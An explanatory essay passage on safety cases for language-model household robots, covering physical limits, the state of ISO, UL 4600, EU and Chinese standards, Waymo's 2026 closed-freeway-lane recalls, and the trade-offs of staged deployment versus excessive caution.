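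If the developer instead argues that the robot recognizes hot containers and leaves them alone, the safety case depends on generalization. A reviewer would want to know how many unseen kettles and pans the developer tested, in how many kitchens, and whether any of the hot ones looked cold. An average over unseen objects, most of them fruit and toys, would not support the claim. The weak point of a generalization study is thus easier to see in a safety case than in a table of results.

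Independent physical limits are valuable because they work even when the policy is wrong. A robot moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and a deceleration a, covers a distance of

vt + v²/2a

before it stops. At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², that is 45 cm. At half the speed it is 16 cm. A speed limit in the motor controller gives this benefit whether the language model has noticed the person or not.

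These limits do not cover every hazard. A gentle arm can still cut someone if it is holding a knife, and a speed limit does not stop a robot from mixing bleach and acid. The usual emergency stop for an arm bolted to the floor is to cut the power, but a humanoid without power may fall on someone nearby. The engineering association IEEE (2025) warned that most robot standards are written for fixed or statically stable machines and do not cover this instability.

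### Where the standards stand

As of early December 2026, none of the main standards settles whether a language-model robot is safe enough for a home.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots | Third edition, February 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively, including humanoids | Committee draft |
| ISO 21448 | Road-vehicle hazards that arise without a fault | 2022 edition, under revision |
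| UL 4600 | Vehicles and other products that work without human supervision | Third edition, March 2023 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Health and safety rules for machines sold in the EU | Applies from January 20, 2027 |

The current edition of the main standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025) still does not cover the balancing problem that most humanoids have. ISO 25785-1, the standard meant to address it, was a draft under committee review in June 2026. Work on the draft began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication before mid-2028 is unlikely. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO lists household robots as out of scope and points to other standards for them, such as ISO 13482.

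ISO 21448 covers the relevant kind of hazard but applies to road vehicles. It includes activities during operation as well as design and testing (ISO, 2022), which suits hazards that appear only in use. ISO is at an early stage of revising the standard and began studying a working draft on July 3 (ISO, 2026).

UL 4600 comes closest to what a buyer of a household robot would want, because it covers products other than vehicles and requires a safety case. It does not prescribe a technology or design. The scope published by GlobalSpec describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so a company can conform and still have an incomplete safety case. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an assessment report states how far the developer met the requirements, but the developer can keep the safety case itself private, so the public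 may see little of the argument.

In July 2026, the EU dropped its plan to regulate high-risk AI in machines' safety functions under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and that they must apply by August 2, 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that this temporarily leaves manufacturers without equivalent AI-specific obligations. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the general health and safety requirements apply in the meantime. Both are right, so from January 2027 until the new rules apply, manufacturers will have to make safe machines but will have less specific guidance on showing that the learned parts are safe.

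China is moving quickly to set standards for humanoid robots. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a draft plan calls for these standards by 2028, including methods for testing capabilities. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on December 2 the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards. One would set ethical requirements, and eight others would cover areas including mechanical and electrical safety. All of these standards are still only planned, so they cannot guide deployment decisions this winter.

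Researchers have not filled the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with software robustness or standards.

### Robotaxis and closed lanes

Robotaxis have the best public record of how learned driving performs after deployment. US regulators require safety recalls, and the recall documents give dates, numbers of vehicles and descriptions of the defect. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has the largest record in 2026, and its trouble with closed freeway lanes shows how a system can perform well on average and still fail repeatedly in the same situation.

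On April 11, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp. At least five similar events followed on April 19, according to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into active construction areas, CBT News reports. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began updating their software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

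The update did not solve the problem. Waymo counted eight more closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 10, another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, calling the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers were present in the construction zones (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It is still working on the remedy.

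Waymo also says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This can be true even with eleven events in 40 days, which is about one per 16,000 vehicle-days if the whole fleet was on the road every day. That average looks excellent, but for a road worker the relevant figure is how often the cars drove into a closed lane when they encountered one. Nobody can calculate that from a count of failures alone.

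No one was hurt in the eleven events, and the cars hit nothing. This is reassuring, but by the same rule for zero failures, eleven events without an injury are compatible with an injury in up to 24% of such events. The true uncertainty is larger because the events were not independent. On November 9, for example, three cars entered the same closure. Because the cars run the same software, they share its weaknesses, so these three entries are closer to one trial than to three.

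The public evidence doesn't show that these closures were out-of-distribution for Waymo's software. Outsiders can't inspect its training data, which almost certainly includes construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two possible causes for the earlier incidents: the car failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Only the first looks like a failure to recognize something unfamiliar, since the second could have occurred in a familiar scene where the software made the wrong trade-off.

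But the June update was itself a kind of generalization claim. Waymo developed it after a known set of incidents, and it had to work at closures with other layouts of cones, signs and traffic. By October, it was clear that it didn't always work. Something similar may have happened with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Regulators are investigating whether the fix worked, and most of the violations in that inquiry came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

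This affects what California should ask for before it lifts the ban. To show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than 1% of closed lanes, Waymo would need about 300 different closures without an incident. At least some should have layouts the engineers did not use while preparing the fix.

### What this says about language-model robots

The incidents are weak evidence about language models. The recall describes a driving system, not a chat model that gives commands, and a freeway has marked lanes, detailed maps and legal rules that a kitchen lacks. These differences also make Waymo's failure rate a poor basis for estimating a household robot's. A language model might handle some road closures better, since its web data include plenty of text about road signs and police.

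The reasoning about deployment applies better to household robots. A company's robots can also perform well on average but fail repeatedly in a rare condition, and an update can fix the failures already seen without preventing the next ones. Robots running the same software would have the same weakness in every home. The problem may even be harder for household robots, because their tasks vary more and they have a much shorter record. Figure's Helix 2.5, for instance, still failed in 44% of trials in its 30 rented homes.

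Public records of household robots' failures may also be less complete. Passers-by filmed the Waymo car as it tried to overtake the police, and a regulator collects reports on defects. When a robot puts a hot pan on a plastic tray in someone's kitchen, the only witness may be the owner, who has no reason to tell anyone but the manufacturer.

### The case for deploying without a proof

Engineers can object that this is too much to require, since no developer can show in advance that a robot will handle every situation. They can also argue that a robot doesn't need to generalize broadly if its developers limit where it works, watch it closely and can stop it.

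Warehouse robots support the objection. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows thousands of kinds of items, works in an area without people, and calls for help with items it cannot handle. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, put the reliability of such robots above 99%, based on interviews with roboticists. They argue that a robot that doesn't transfer to new settings is acceptable in some warehouses and factories, because the owner can design the site around it. They don't extend this argument to homes, where generalizing to new objects and layouts is the main bottleneck.

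A household robot could imitate part of this by asking for help. Suppose it recognizes 90% of unfamiliar chores and leaves them to its owner. The remaining failures would be

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 0.1 × 20% = 0.095% + 0.1% = 0.195%.

Having the robot hand over chores that a detector flags as unfamiliar lowers the failure rate from 1.1% to 0.2%, without making the robot any better at those chores. It hands over 4.5% of its chores, or about one a day, plus any false alarms. This is worthwhile for many owners. But the generalization claim now depends on the detector instead of the policy, and the detector has to recognize kinds of novelty that its developers did not foresee. The chores it misses may also be the worst ones, such as handling a familiar-looking bottle with an unfamiliar liquid in it.

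Staged release can address some of the uncertainty that remains after testing. When Waymo enters a new city, it runs closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. A household robot company could start with a supervisor present, continue with remote monitoring in 100 homes, and expand only if the robots perform well. At 20 chores a day each, 100 robots would complete 30,000 chores in 15 days. Because these chores would take place in real homes and include a roughly realistic share of unfamiliar ones, they would be far more informative than a laboratory test of the same size. With a failure rate of 1.1%, the company would see about 22 failures a day and would soon learn that most came from unfamiliar chores.

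Monitoring also lets a company narrow the operating conditions when something goes wrong. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Until it had a remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and changed its maps. According to NHTSA, all affected cars had this interim update by April 20. The freeway halt is the same kind of measure. The cars kept driving on other streets, and Waymo did not first have to teach them to handle every closed lane. The weakness is that Waymo narrowed the conditions only after the incidents.

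Excessive caution can also do harm. If Waymo's 95% figure is right, its cars have 5 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers have 100. Delaying deployment until someone proves the cars can handle every unusual road closure would mean accepting the other 95 crashes. Even if rare conditions doubled the cars' total to 10, the delay would have been a mistake on those numbers. The figure is Waymo's own, and the comparison is fair only if the cars and the human drivers travel on similar roads in similar weather, but the argument doesn't require the figure to be exact.

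The argument is weaker for most household robots, because the alternative is a person putting away the dishes, which is already very safe. It is stronger for someone who cannot lift a cup or get out of bed without help. That person may reasonably accept a robot that breaks something every week.

The standard of proof should therefore depend on the harm a failure could cause. A robot shouldn't need 30,000 trials without a failure before it may fold towels, since a failed attempt wastes only a minute of the owner's time. If developers had to repeat such a test for every software update, they might also postpone updates that make the robot safer. For breakages, monitoring in the first few hundred homes is probably enough. For burns, crushed fingers and poisoning, no feasible number of trials would be enough, and waiting for the first incident means that a customer gets hurt. For chores that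 carry these risks, the developer needs to build in physical limits or leave the chore out.

A company that releases a robot in stages also has to treat each extension as a new distribution. If the first 100 homes had no young children, a year without incidents there is little evidence that the robot is safe around toddlers, and the company should return to testing with a supervisor in the room before it sells the robot to families.
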